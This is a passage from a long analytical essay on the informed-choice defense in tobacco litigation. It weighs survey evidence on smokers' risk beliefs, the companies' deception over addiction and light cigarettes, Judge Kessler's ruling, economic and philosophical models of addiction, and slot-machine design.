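Slovic and Weinstein argued that these answers are not reliable evidence of what people believe. The Annenberg-II survey asked how many of 100 lifelong smokers would die of lung cancer, and the median answer was about 55. Two questions later, the interviewers pointed out that all 100 would die of something, and asked people to divide the deaths among car accidents, heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and everything else. The average answer for lung cancer was now about 26.

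Viscusi replied that the second question lowered the answer. Lung cancer always came fourth on the list, and by then many people had assigned most of their 100 deaths. Even so, 26 was well above the true figure. He also argued that people had only moved deaths from lung cancer to heart disease and stroke, which smoking also causes, so their estimate of the total harm had not fallen. His point about the order of the list is convincing, but his point about the total is weaker. Many non-smokers die of heart disease and stroke, and the second question did not ask people to count only deaths caused by smoking.

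He also argued that if people were guessing, their answers should vary at random from one survey to the next. But guesses can also produce a stable average, because some people say "fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, asked current and former smokers a similar question about 1,000 smokers, and 19 percent of them answered exactly 500.

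Krosnick and colleagues also point out that Viscusi's question leaves out how much the 100 people smoked and for how long. The risk depends heavily on both, so it is unclear what the correct answer is.

### The next cigarette

Slovic (1998) objected in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?* that people decide to smoke one cigarette at a time, not to smoke for forty years. Someone who smokes a pack a day for forty years makes that decision about 300,000 times. Each cigarette may seem harmless even to a person who fully accepts that a lifetime of smoking is dangerous.

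He tested this on high school students in a small coastal town in Oregon, asking them about a person who smokes a pack a day from the age of 16. Nearly all of them, smokers included, agreed that this would eventually harm the person's health. But of the 50 students who smoked at least six cigarettes a day, about a third also agreed that there is "really no risk at all" for the first few years. About 40 percent thought the very next cigarette would probably do no harm, and half thought that harmful effects were rare until someone had smoked steadily for many years. Non-smokers were much less likely to agree with any of these last three statements.

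The sample was small and local, and not all of these answers are wrong. A single cigarette probably does very little measurable harm, and most of the diseases smoking causes take many years to appear. The belief that the first few years carry no risk is harder to defend, and it was also found elsewhere. In a 1989 national survey, 21 percent of smokers aged 12 to 18 thought it safe to smoke for only a year or two, compared with 3 percent of those who had never smoked.

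Slovic's objection therefore shows that many young smokers did not connect the long-term danger with their smoking at the time, not that they were unaware of the danger. This matters more if, as he also argued, they underestimated how hard it would be to quit.

### Other people's lungs

Viscusi asked people how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer. A smoker could answer 37 and still expect to be among the other 63. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, and Slovic listed Viscusi's failure to account for it among the main faults in his work.

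Viscusi replied that the evidence for smokers' optimism about their own risk came from a flawed kind of question. Researchers asked people whether their own risk was above or below average, and few people like to describe themselves as worse than average at anything, including driving. In his view, the optimism disappeared when people rated their own risk and other people's separately. He also cited polls in which smokers said the danger applied to them. In 1990, 93 percent of smokers said that smoking was harmful to their health, and in 1993, 65 percent told Gallup that it had already harmed them.

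Weinstein's later evidence came from a survey that avoided the flawed question by not asking smokers to compare themselves with others. In 2003 the Health Information National Trends Survey, a telephone survey of 6,369 American adults, randomly divided current smokers into two groups. Interviewers asked one group how likely the average smoker was to develop lung cancer, and the other how likely they themselves were to develop it. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), the first group rated the average smoker's risk at 3.77, and the second rated their own at 3.17.

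The smokers were also vague about their own risk. Those who smoked more each day rated their risk of lung cancer hardly any higher, although the real risk rises steeply with the number of cigarettes. The smokers rated their chance of getting lung cancer slightly above their chance of getting any cancer at all, which is impossible. More than half agreed that exercise can undo most of the effects of smoking.

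One weakness is that the survey did not ask smokers about their risk if they kept smoking. A smoker who is about to quit can reasonably expect a lower risk than the average smoker. But many smokers expect to quit in time, and not all of them will. In a 2001 survey, 60 percent of smokers said they would stop before they had a serious health problem (Cummings, Hyland and colleagues, *Are smokers adequately informed about the health risks of smoking and medicinal nicotine?*, 2004).

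Viscusi also replied that optimistic answers do not lead to careless behavior. In studies for the Environmental Protection Agency, he found no sign of the bias in the safety precautions that people took. However, *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* cites a finding that smokers who underestimated their own chance of cancer were less likely to quit than those who judged it accurately.

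### Ten times too high and still too low

Krosnick and colleagues found that the same person can both overestimate and underestimate the danger. Suppose a smoker believes that 30 in 100 smokers and 10 in 100 non-smokers get lung cancer. The table compares those beliefs with rounded estimates of the true risk for people who smoke a pack a day for 20 years starting at age 20 and for people who never smoke. The estimates are for deaths rather than cases, but most people who get lung cancer die of it.

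| | Smokers (absolute risk) | Non-smokers | Risk added by smoking | Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' (relative risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker's belief | 30 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 3 |
| True figures | about 3 in 100 | about 0.4 in 100 | about 2.6 in 100 | about 7 |

The smoker's estimate of the lung cancer risk for smokers is ten times too high, so judged by his answer to Viscusi's question, he overestimates the risk. But his estimate for non-smokers is 25 times too high. Because he thinks lung cancer is common in everyone, he believes that smoking triples the risk when it really multiplies it by about seven.

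In a telephone survey in 2000, current and former smokers estimated on average that 480 in 1,000 smokers and 216 in 1,000 people who had never smoked would get lung cancer. Almost all of them overestimated the absolute risk, but about 75 percent underestimated the relative risk, which is how many times more likely smokers are than non-smokers to get the disease. About 15 percent thought smokers were no more likely to get it. In surveys in 2006 and 2009, close to 80 percent of current and former smokers underestimated the relative risk, as did about 60 percent of people who had never smoked.

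An economist can fairly answer that relative risk is the wrong measure. Tripling a one-in-a-million risk is nothing to worry about, and a sensible person cares about how much risk smoking adds. The smoker in the table thinks it adds 20 chances in 100 of lung cancer, which is more than enough warning. If people decided whether to smoke based on the added risk, Viscusi could accept all of the later findings and keep his conclusion.

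Krosnick and colleagues doubt that people decide this way. In each of their three surveys, people with a fairly high estimate of relative risk (at the 75th percentile) were 14 to 18 percentage points more likely to have quit smoking than people with a fairly low estimate (at the 25th). The same comparison for added risk gave differences of 0.3, 1.6 and 6.6 points, and only the last was statistically significant. They note that Viscusi's own research in Spain also found that relative risk better predicted who smoked.

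These results are correlations, and people who have quit may come to see smoking as more dangerous, while people who continue may play the danger down. Still, the results cast doubt on whether smokers acted on the high risk estimates they gave in Viscusi's surveys. They also complicate his prediction that accurate information would lead more people to smoke. A smoker who learned both true figures would find that lung cancer was rarer than he had thought but that smoking caused far more of it, and nobody has shown which discovery would affect him more.

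### Hearing, counting and grasping

Much of this dispute comes from using "know" in three senses. A smoker may have heard that smoking is dangerous, be able to put an accurate number on the danger, or understand what a smoking-related disease would be like and what the odds mean for her own life.

Most smokers had heard that smoking was dangerous, but their knowledge had gaps, and they were poor judges of how much they knew. Of the 1,046 smokers whom Cummings and colleagues surveyed in 2001, 94 percent considered themselves adequately informed about the health risks. Yet 39 percent of their answers to questions about those risks were wrong or "don't know". Thirty-seven years after the surgeon general's 1964 report, a third did not reject the statement that cigarettes had still not been proven to cause cancer. Half did not reject the statement that only about one in ten smokers dies because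 of smoking. This is hard to reconcile with Viscusi's surveys, in which the average estimate was about 50 in 100, and again suggests that people's answers depend on the form of the question.

Almost nobody knew the size of the risks from smoking. In the 2000 survey, about 0.3 percent of people gave the correct absolute risk and 1.5 percent gave the correct relative risk. People who overestimated the risk did not know it accurately, although they may still have been adequately warned.

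Whether smokers grasped the danger is the hardest of the three to measure. Slovic argued that risk combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it is, and that he had seen no evidence that young people realistically understood what having lung cancer is like. Slovic (2000), in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, added that people judge danger largely by feeling. He described patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio whose brain injuries had weakened their emotions but left their memory and logic intact. They could reason well about a choice and still make ruinous decisions. A smoker who can recite a statistic but isn't frightened by it may have a milder form of the same problem.

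More recent studies suggest that smokers can fear lung cancer and still misunderstand it. In *Lung cancer screening*, a 2015 study, long-term smokers described lung cancer as a "horrible death", but when asked about its causes they talked mainly about factories, asbestos and fumes, and mentioned tobacco late. In a 2016 survey, *Attitudes towards lung cancer screening in socioeconomically deprived and heavy smoking communities*, 44 percent of current smokers expected to get lung cancer at some point, yet 30 percent agreed that after a clear scan a person could go on smoking without worrying about it. That survey included only about 45 current smokers. "We know the facts, yet we still smoke," said one Australian smoker quoted in *Knowledge of the signs and symptoms and risk factors of lung cancer*.

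Neither the common knowledge rule nor assumption of risk requires that smokers could estimate the risk numerically. Viscusi's surveys help the companies most with the common knowledge rule, which depends on the public's beliefs, not the plaintiff's. They help only for the years since 1985.

Smokers might need to have understood more for the informed-choice defense to be morally sound, because it treats their decision as a reason to leave them with the loss. But they can't be required to grasp the danger completely, since nobody knows what lung cancer is like before having it. Slovic himself mentions patients who must decide whether to have their larynx removed because of throat cancer. A doctor can tell them they will almost certainly lose their normal speech, but can hardly convey how that will feel. Most people would still consider their consent valid if the doctor had been honest and the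 patients had understood the explanation.

A fair moral standard for smokers would similarly require them to have believed that the danger was serious and that it applied to them as much as to anyone else who smoked as they did. Viscusi's surveys are good evidence that most smokers believed the danger was serious, but the 2003 survey is good evidence that many did not fully apply it to themselves. Some smokers surely met both conditions, including many of those who told Gallup that cigarettes had already damaged their health, but we can't identify them from an average.

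## What did tobacco companies do to keep smokers uninformed?

The fifth condition of the informed-choice defense is that the firm dealt fairly with the consumer. The most thorough examination of whether cigarette companies did so came in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal lawsuit in which Viscusi, Slovic and Weinstein testified. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most, but not all, of the ways the government alleged. The acts most relevant to smokers' knowledge are the companies' public denials that smoking caused disease or addiction, and their sale of "light" cigarettes to people worried about their health.

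### The Frank Statement

On January 4, 1954, a group of tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at about 43 million Americans. Recent experiments on mice had suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer. The advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954), cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" as saying there was no proof of such a link. The sponsors wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and considered people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

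Tobacco companies also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They said a scientist of high reputation would direct it, with advice from others who had no stake in the industry. But the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the industry's new research committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

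The companies later argued that they had kept these promises. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), filed in the federal case, describes more than $300 million in grants to nearly 1,200 scientists over 45 years. The scientists produced at least 6,400 publications, some reporting links between smoking and disease. The companies also pointed out that scientists still disagreed in 1954, and Kessler accepted that no consensus existed until the surgeon general's 1964 report.

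This is a good answer to the charge that all of the research was a sham. But few smokers read scientific journals, and the companies told them the question remained open. The research supported that message, because paying scientists to look for an answer made it seem that the companies didn't have one. The denials continued long after 1964. In a 1971 interview, Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, said "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous".

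The companies' lawyers said that Cullman and others had sincerely held these opinions. They similarly defended a Brown & Williamson document containing the phrase "doubt is our product", noting that its writer also wanted the industry to stick to well-documented facts. But the writer wanted this because facts would let the industry "dominate a controversy", and a lasting controversy would leave smokers unsure.

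### Denying addiction

An internal document from 1963 contained the words "nicotine is addictive" and described the business as selling an addictive drug. The Massachusetts Superior Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law After Trial*, a 2016 judgment about Marlboro Lights, contrasts this document with the companies' public denials. The companies were still disputing the word "addictive" before Congress in 1994.

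In their brief, the companies called this a disagreement about definitions. The surgeon general had classified smoking as a habit in 1964, partly because it did not intoxicate people or make them antisocial. The surgeon general called it an addiction only in 1988, under a broader definition. One of the government's experts agreed that the companies had never denied quitting was hard.

For the years before 1988, this is a reasonable defense of the companies' choice of words, but a less persuasive defense of what they led smokers to believe. Someone deciding whether to start smoking needs to know how likely he is to manage to quit, whatever scientists call the difficulty. If he thinks he can quit whenever he likes, he will underestimate his own danger even if he knows exactly how many lifelong smokers get lung cancer.

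### How light cigarettes misled smokers

In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices advertising, began measuring the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way. Philip Morris introduced Marlboro Lights in 1971 and printed "Lowered Tar & Nicotine" on every pack. In 1995 the machine measured 11 milligrams of tar and 0.8 milligrams of nicotine from a Marlboro Light, compared with 16 and 1.1 from a regular Marlboro, or "Red".

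The main difference was in the filter, which in Marlboro Lights had tiny, almost invisible holes that let in air and diluted the smoke. The testing machine left the holes open and took the same puffs regardless of how much nicotine it got. A smoker who wanted more nicotine could puff harder, hold the smoke in longer, smoke closer to the butt, light more cigarettes, or cover the holes with lips or fingers. Researchers call this compensation, and smokers mostly do it without noticing.

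In a simplified calculation, a smoker who wants 1.1 milligrams of nicotine from a cigarette that yields 0.8 when smoked by the machine has to draw about 38 percent more smoke than the machine does. If tar rises in proportion, he takes in about 15 milligrams instead of 11, nearly as much as a Red yields by machine.

In a 1975 study, Philip Morris researchers found that Marlboro smokers who were given Lights did not reduce their smoke intake at all. William Farone, the company's director of applied research from 1976 to 1984, testified that it could have made a filter that prevented compensation, but wanted Lights to satisfy smokers as much as Reds did. He denied that the company had placed the filter's ventilation holes so that smokers would cover them. An expert for Philip Morris testified that later studies showed smokers of Lights did take in less tar and nicotine, but the Massachusetts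 judge found his analysis unconvincing. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that most people who switched to low-tar brands, and perhaps nearly all, had not substantially changed their exposure or lowered their risk.

Philip Morris's own market research showed that smokers believed light cigarettes were safer. In 1974 its researchers reported that people took the word "lowered" on the Marlboro Lights pack to mean "better for your health". The Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the company in 1979 that the "simple and single" appeal of low-tar cigarettes was that smokers thought them less harmful. James Morgan, who managed the brand and later ran the company, testified that the vast majority of consumers were very unlikely to know about compensation, the tendency of smokers to puff harder or more often on low-tar cigarettes to get their usual nicotine. By the mid-1990s Marlboro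 Lights was the best-selling cigarette in the country.

Some responsibility lies with the government, which designed the test and published the numbers. *Consumer acceptable risk* (Cummings, Brown and Douglas, 2006) examined opening statements from four trials, in which the companies argued that they had lowered tar because public health experts recommended it. All three researchers had worked for plaintiffs suing the industry, but the argument they report has some force. It could excuse a company for selling low-tar cigarettes in good faith, but not Philip Morris for keeping "Lowered Tar & Nicotine" on the pack until 2003, almost three decades after its own study.

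### Kessler's ruling and the corrections

The government sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed mainly at organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. Her 2012 *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarizes the findings. The companies knew by January 1964 that scientists agreed smoking caused lung cancer, but kept denying it. They also knew that nicotine was addictive and denied that. They understood that smokers compensate for low-tar cigarettes by smoking them more intensely, but they concealed this and made false statements about the cigarettes to reassure smokers and "dissuade them from quitting".

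Philip Morris and its parent company said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld the judgment and the main findings in 2009.

The racketeering law allowed Kessler to prevent future fraud but not to compensate people for past fraud. She decided that she could not make the companies pay for programs to help smokers quit, CSP Daily News reported. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, she banned terms such as "light", "low tar" and "mild", and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects:

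- the health effects of smoking
- the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine
- the lack of any significant health benefit from low-tar and light cigarettes
- the companies' design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine
- the health effects of secondhand smoke

According to FindLaw, the companies spent about a decade fighting over the wording of the statements, including the phrase "here is the truth". The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018.

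Signs in shops took longer still. Judge Paul Friedman signed the order for them on December 6, 2022, according to Convenience Store News. The order took effect on July 1, 2023, and gave the companies three months to put up signs in about 200,000 shops, where they would stay for 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*. Shops could take them down from July 1, 2025, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Tobacco Signage Requirements Expire*. By then, almost nineteen years after the ruling, many of the smokers the companies had misled had died.

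### Can a company that misled smokers say they were informed?

Critics argue that a company cannot defend itself by saying smokers understood the danger if it worked to prevent that understanding. They claim both that the deception left smokers with false beliefs and that it would be unfair to let a company use this defense after trying to deceive people, even if the attempt failed.

The fairness claim is attractive, but it applies only when the deception affected the buyer's choice. Suppose a seller turns back a used car's odometer, and the buyer's friend warns him that the mileage looks too low. The seller can hardly use that warning as a defense, since he faked the odometer to make such warnings seem wrong. But if the buyer had seen the service records, knew the true mileage and wanted the car anyway, the trick did not affect his choice. The seller may deserve punishment for trying to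 deceive him, but the buyer consented.

A smoker who saw through the tobacco companies' denials may still have made an informed choice. A reasonable rule would make the company prove that he did. The company created the uncertainty about what smokers believed, so its defense should fail when the evidence can't settle the question.

The companies replied that they could easily prove that smokers knew the danger. Warnings had been on every pack since 1966, and their brief cited Viscusi's testimony that awareness of the danger had reached "saturation" long ago and that the public did not believe the companies' denials. They also used Slovic's work against the government, reasoning that if smokers decide by feeling rather than by weighing the risks, as he had argued, false statements about the risks could hardly have mattered to them.

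Given Viscusi's surveys, this reply is fairly strong for later smokers on the general question of whether smoking is dangerous. It does not work for light cigarettes, because nothing in the pack warnings indicated that they were as dangerous as any others. A smoker who took the warnings seriously had more reason to buy light cigarettes, and Philip Morris sold them to worried smokers as a safer choice, which they were not. The company's strategic plan for 1992 to 1996 listed concern about health as one of only two major influences on what smokers had bought over the previous fifty years.

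This also answers the companies' complaint that the government had accused them of two contradictory frauds, denying that cigarettes were dangerous and claiming that some were safer. The two messages suited different smokers, since those who doubted the danger could carry on as before and those who believed in it could switch to Lights.

At the Massachusetts trial, Philip Morris produced articles and public service advertisements about compensation, some of them decades old, to show that the public could have known about it. The judge thought that isolated reports could hardly outweigh a reassuring message on every pack. One of the company's own witnesses testified, for another purpose, that specific warnings can work where general ones do not. A state campaign that began in the mid-1990s had told Massachusetts smokers that light cigarettes were no safer and had explained compensation. In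 a study based on 1998 data, smokers there had significantly different beliefs about light cigarettes from smokers in the rest of the country, which suggests that the pack warnings had not already taught everyone what the campaign did.

### The smoker who would have smoked anyway

A company can concede all of this and still argue that its lies did not harm people who would have smoked just as much without them. This is a good defense against a fraud claim in a suit over illness, because a lie did not cause a smoker's cancer if he would have smoked the same number of equally dangerous cigarettes for the same number of years anyway.

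Even if a smoker would have made the same choice had he known more, that does not show that he accepted the risk. A patient has not given informed consent if the surgeon lied about the danger, even if the patient would have agreed to the operation after hearing the truth. A company that argues about what the smoker would have chosen is making a different defense from one based on what he knew and chose, though its argument may be relevant to damages.

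Consumer protection law can treat the lie itself as an injury, as it did in the Massachusetts case. The buyers sued over what they had paid, not over their health, and did not have to prove that they had relied on the label. The judge compared them to a man who buys a dandruff shampoo only because he likes its texture. If the shampoo does nothing for dandruff and the label raised the price he paid, he has still lost money.

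The comparison is imperfect, because Philip Morris charged the same for Lights as for Reds. The judge answered that a truthful label would have lowered what people would pay for Lights, and that the company did not set its prices through ordinary competition. But he could not determine the amount of the loss. The buyers asked for at least $512.9 million, and he awarded the statutory minimum of $25 for each of 197,700 people, or just under $5 million before interest.

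### What would show that smokers relied on the deception

Kessler's findings do not show whether any particular smoker relied on the companies' lies. The government had to prove that reasonable consumers would take such statements into account, but it did not have to prove that any given person had believed them. Florida smokers who sue for fraud must now prove reliance.

The clearest evidence would be a change in plans, for example if a woman had decided to quit after a doctor warned her about her cough, but then bought Lights instead and told her husband they were safer. Having smoked Lights is much weaker evidence, because she may have preferred the taste.

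To find out whether hearing the truth would have led smokers as a group to quit, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not hear it, and count how many quit. The evidence from the Massachusetts trial included no such comparison. An economist testifying for the buyers showed that Marlboro Lights' market share stopped growing after 2001, when the National Cancer Institute published its findings, and was falling by 2008. But smokers who left the brand may have switched to another rather than quit. In a 2002 survey of 276 people who had smoked Lights, most said they would not buy the less safe of two otherwise identical cigarettes at any price. The judge gave the survey little weight, partly because only three respondents lived in Massachusetts and partly because the questions were so confusing that one respondent called it "the worst survey I have ever seen".

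From late 2002, Philip Morris put leaflets on some packs telling smokers not to assume that Lights were less harmful, and many customers kept buying them. Defense lawyers can point to these customers as people who learned the truth about light cigarettes and went on smoking, but a decision to keep smoking after thirty years of nicotine does not show what the smoker would have done with the same leaflet at twenty.

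## Does addiction make a choice involuntary?

The smokers who kept buying Marlboro Lights after reading the leaflets may have had the knowledge that the informed-choice defense requires. The defense also requires that they chose freely, and addiction casts doubt on that. Repeated use of an addictive product makes people want it more and makes stopping hard, often so hard that they keep using it after deciding to stop.

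The first choice to use an addictive product differs from the later ones. Someone offered a first cigarette loses almost nothing by refusing it. After ten years of smoking, the same person may face craving, irritability and poor concentration if she refuses one. The defense has to cover the later choices as well as the first, because a single cigarette does very little harm. Smokers get sick from the thousands that follow, most of which they smoke while dependent.

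### How many smokers quit

In 2022, 28.8 million American adults smoked, and 67.7 percent of them wanted to quit. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024), 53.3 percent tried that year, but only 8.8 percent succeeded, or about one in six of those who tried. The paper defined success as at least six months without smoking. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, 15.3 percent succeeded, compared with 5.6 percent of those 45 and over. Only 38.3 percent of those who tried used counseling or medication, which improve the chances of quitting.

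Defense lawyers can cite a report from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that 66.5 percent of adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021. This is compatible with the 8.8 percent figure, because a smoker with an 8.8 percent chance of quitting each year has about a 60 percent chance of quitting within ten years if she never relapses. But the 66.5 percent figure includes people who were never very dependent and leaves out smokers who died before quitting. Most smokers can evidently quit at some point, though a smoker who wants to quit in any given year will probably fail.

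### The rational addict

The account of addiction most helpful to sellers comes from the economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They describe an addict as someone carrying out a consistent plan. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends partly on how much of the product she uses now, *c*, and on a stock of past use, *S*. The stock grows as she uses the product and fades at a rate δ:

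change in *S* = *c* − δ*S*

If the product is harmful, heavier past use leaves a person with poorer health, lower earnings or less pleasure from the same amount. But it can also make the next dose more valuable to her, as when a cigarette relieves a craving that earlier cigarettes created. A rational person adds the future harm to the shop price and buys only if the product is still worth it.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later. Past use must raise the value of present use, but that is not enough, because the growing harm pulls the other way. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is:

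(σ + 2δ) × *a* > *b*

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, *a* measures how much past use raises the value of present use, and *b* measures how quickly the harm from adding to the stock increases. If δ is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.2, the left side is 1.1 for someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and the product is not addictive for her. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the left side rises to 1.5 and the product is addictive.

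In the model, use of a strongly addictive product tends to rise if it is above a certain level and fall to zero if it is below. This could explain why few people smoke lightly for long, why many quit abruptly, and how a divorce or a lost job can start a lasting addiction.

If Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction is right, the informed-choice defense covers dependent smokers as well as beginners, because the smoker foresaw her dependence and thought smoking was worth it. But Becker and Murphy count a person as rational even if she gives the future almost no weight. They also assume that she knows what the product will do to her, and manufacturers made it hard for smokers to plan for addiction by denying that cigarettes were addictive.

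### A plan to quit that reverses

In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), the economists Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead. Earlier researchers had checked whether smoking fell in the year before a price increase, but states had passed only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes that far in advance. Gruber and Köszegi instead studied smoking between the date a state passed a tax and the date it took effect, using birth records that included how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell before the price rose, so these women were looking ahead, as Becker and Murphy would predict.

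But a person can look ahead and still fail to follow her own plan. Gruber and Köszegi therefore added present bias to the model, meaning that people give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose quitting causes a smoker 10 units of misery that day and brings 15 units of better health later, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday, she considers quitting on Monday. Both the misery and the benefit are in the future, so she compares 5 with 7.5 and decides to quit. On Monday the misery counts in full, so she compares 10 with 7.5 and keeps smoking, though quitting on Tuesday still seems worthwhile to her.

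The tax data fit both models, so Gruber and Köszegi could not use them to tell which was right. As evidence of present bias, they cited psychological experiments and the many smokers who fail to carry out plans to quit or look for ways to commit themselves to quitting. In *Smoking Internalities*, an article for a wider audience, Gruber said there was little evidence for the traditional model. That is too harsh, since the traditional model also fits the tax data.

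The choice between the rational model and one with present bias matters for policy. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the harm to others. Under the rational model, the government should ignore the $30 because smokers have already taken it into account. They estimate that if smokers have even modest present bias, the best cigarette tax could be at least a dollar a pack higher.

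In a reply from the Cato Institute, the writer said they also preferred not to smoke but wanted to make that decision freely, not because of a tax. This is a reasonable objection to the tax, but it gives less support to a company that cites a smoker's purchases as proof that she accepted the risk. If she plans to quit every Sunday and buys a pack every Monday, she has made both decisions, but the company relies only on the purchase.

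### Wanting not to want it

Philosophers have asked whether an addict wants to have the desire he acts on. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), imagined two addicts with equally powerful cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries to resist it but fails. The willing addict is glad to have it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict was responsible for taking the drug, even though he could not have stopped himself.

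On this view, the defense succeeds against a contented smoker but fails against one who is fighting a craving she cannot resist. Courts would struggle to apply this distinction, attractive as it is, because a smoker can easily tell an interviewer that she wants to quit, and wanting to quit doesn't show that she is unable to.

In *Addiction as Defect of the Will* (1999), R. Jay Wallace argued that a craving captures an addicted person's attention and makes the drug look appealing, so that she can judge it best to refuse and still find it very hard to act on that judgment. He rejected the idea that the craving simply overpowers her, and held that she has less control than other people but keeps some of it.

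*Cheeseburger Kingpins* (Brown, 2026), a law review note arguing for legal recognition of food addiction, reads the phrase "defect of the will" as blaming addicts for weakness. But Wallace was describing an impairment, which is usually a reason to blame someone less. Brown makes a stronger claim, arguing from brain research that addicts eventually lose the capacity to say no because withdrawal activates the brain's stress system, which weakens the prefrontal cortex's ability to restrain cravings. Millions of people have quit smoking, which is evidence against that claim, at least for cigarettes.

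The psychologist Gene Heyman's *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) centers on evidence such as large national surveys, in which most people who had once been dependent on illegal drugs no longer were. Many had stopped without treatment, often because of family, work or money. Reasons like these can lead someone to stop using drugs, but they cannot stop a seizure. The philosopher Hanna Pickard similarly argues that addicts usually keep some control, and that others can hold them responsible without condemning them.

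Heyman's and Pickard's accounts weaken the defense but do not defeat it. If a dependent smoker has reduced control, a jury could reasonably assign her a smaller share of the fault, as comparative fault allows. The old rule that her choice bars recovery altogether would be harder to justify.

### Did she accept the addiction too?

A defender of the companies can grant that dependent smokers have little control and still argue that they chose to become dependent, because everyone knows cigarettes are addictive and a person who starts smoking accepts the addiction along with the other risks. The law treats drunk drivers the same way. A man who crashes cannot excuse himself by saying he was too drunk to steer, because he was sober when he began drinking.

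An adult who understood how hard quitting would be and started anyway can fairly be held to that choice. But choosing to start makes a smoker responsible for her later smoking only to the extent that she understood what she was starting. A student who expects to smoke for a year or two has not accepted thirty years of dependence, even if she has heard that cigarettes are addictive. Justice Riordan reasoned similarly when he divided fault in Quebec, blaming only the smokers who could have learned of the diseases before they became dependent.

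The reply also fails if the manufacturer secretly made the product more addictive than the buyer had reason to expect.

### Controlling the nicotine

Engstrom and Rabin (2021) recount in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* that internal documents that came out from 1993 onward revealed that the tobacco companies had long manipulated nicotine. According to one of the corrective statements that followed Judge Kessler's ruling, the companies chose filters and cigarette paper to increase the nicotine smokers took in, added ammonia to make the smoke less harsh, and controlled the tobacco blend. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, so a smoker gets a small reward after nearly every puff, and this repetition strengthens the habit.

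In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration told Congress that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about twice the usual amount of nicotine. The company said it used Y-1 to preserve flavor in cigarettes with less tar. That may have been true, but Y-1 also let the company set the dose of nicotine separately from the tar.

Cigarette makers publicly disputed that nicotine was addictive while they were adjusting how much of it smokers got. A company that does this has influenced how freely its customers can quit, so it is in a poor position to treat their continued use as a free choice. Tobacco companies can fairly point out that brewers also control the strength of beer and that customers want a consistent product, but brewers normally print the strength on the label.

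### Near misses and false wins

Slot machines can encourage compulsive play without any drug. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heaviest gamblers told her they no longer played mainly to win, but to stay absorbed in the game. The designers also wanted them to stay absorbed.

One technique is the near miss, in which the jackpot symbol stops just above or below the winning line, making the jackpot look closer than it is. On a simple mechanical reel, every position is equally likely, so the symbol lands next to the line about twice as often as on it. On a modern machine, a computer picks a position on a longer "virtual" reel and shows the matching position on the visible one. If the designer assigns one virtual position to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the blanks beside it, near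 misses are ten times as common as hits.

Another technique presents a loss as a win. A player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, or $1 in total, and one line pays 30 cents. She has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays a winning tune.

Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, tested the effect of the machine's winning sounds. They had 157 people each play 300 spins on a simulated machine. After a loss disguised as a win, one group heard those sounds, another heard nothing, and the third heard the negative sound that followed an ordinary loss. The researchers then showed everyone 20 outcomes, asked whether each was a win or a loss, and asked how many of the 300 spins had paid more than the bet.

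Most people who heard winning sounds called the disguised losses wins, and as a group they significantly overestimated how often they had won. Most people who heard the negative sound classified these losses correctly and estimated their wins more accurately.

The experiment measured what people believed after one session on a simulator, so it does not show that the sounds cause addiction. A casino can also argue that the credit display always shows the player's true balance. But the sounds misled most of the players even with that balance in front of them. The result also suggests a safer design that would cost almost nothing, and a plaintiff in a design defect case has to find such a design.

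### Addiction in tort law

Tort law generally treats addiction as a risk that a seller may have to warn about, but not as an injury in itself. A smoker can argue that the company should have told her nicotine was addictive, but she usually must also have a disease such as cancer to recover damages.

Gregory Keating criticized this rule in a 2021 review on Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship. He argued that the law counts a broken finger or a diseased lung as harm because it interferes with a person's ability to lead a normal life, and that addiction does the same by taking away a person's normal control over what they consume. Brown adds that the Third Restatement's definition of bodily harm already includes disease and impaired bodily function.

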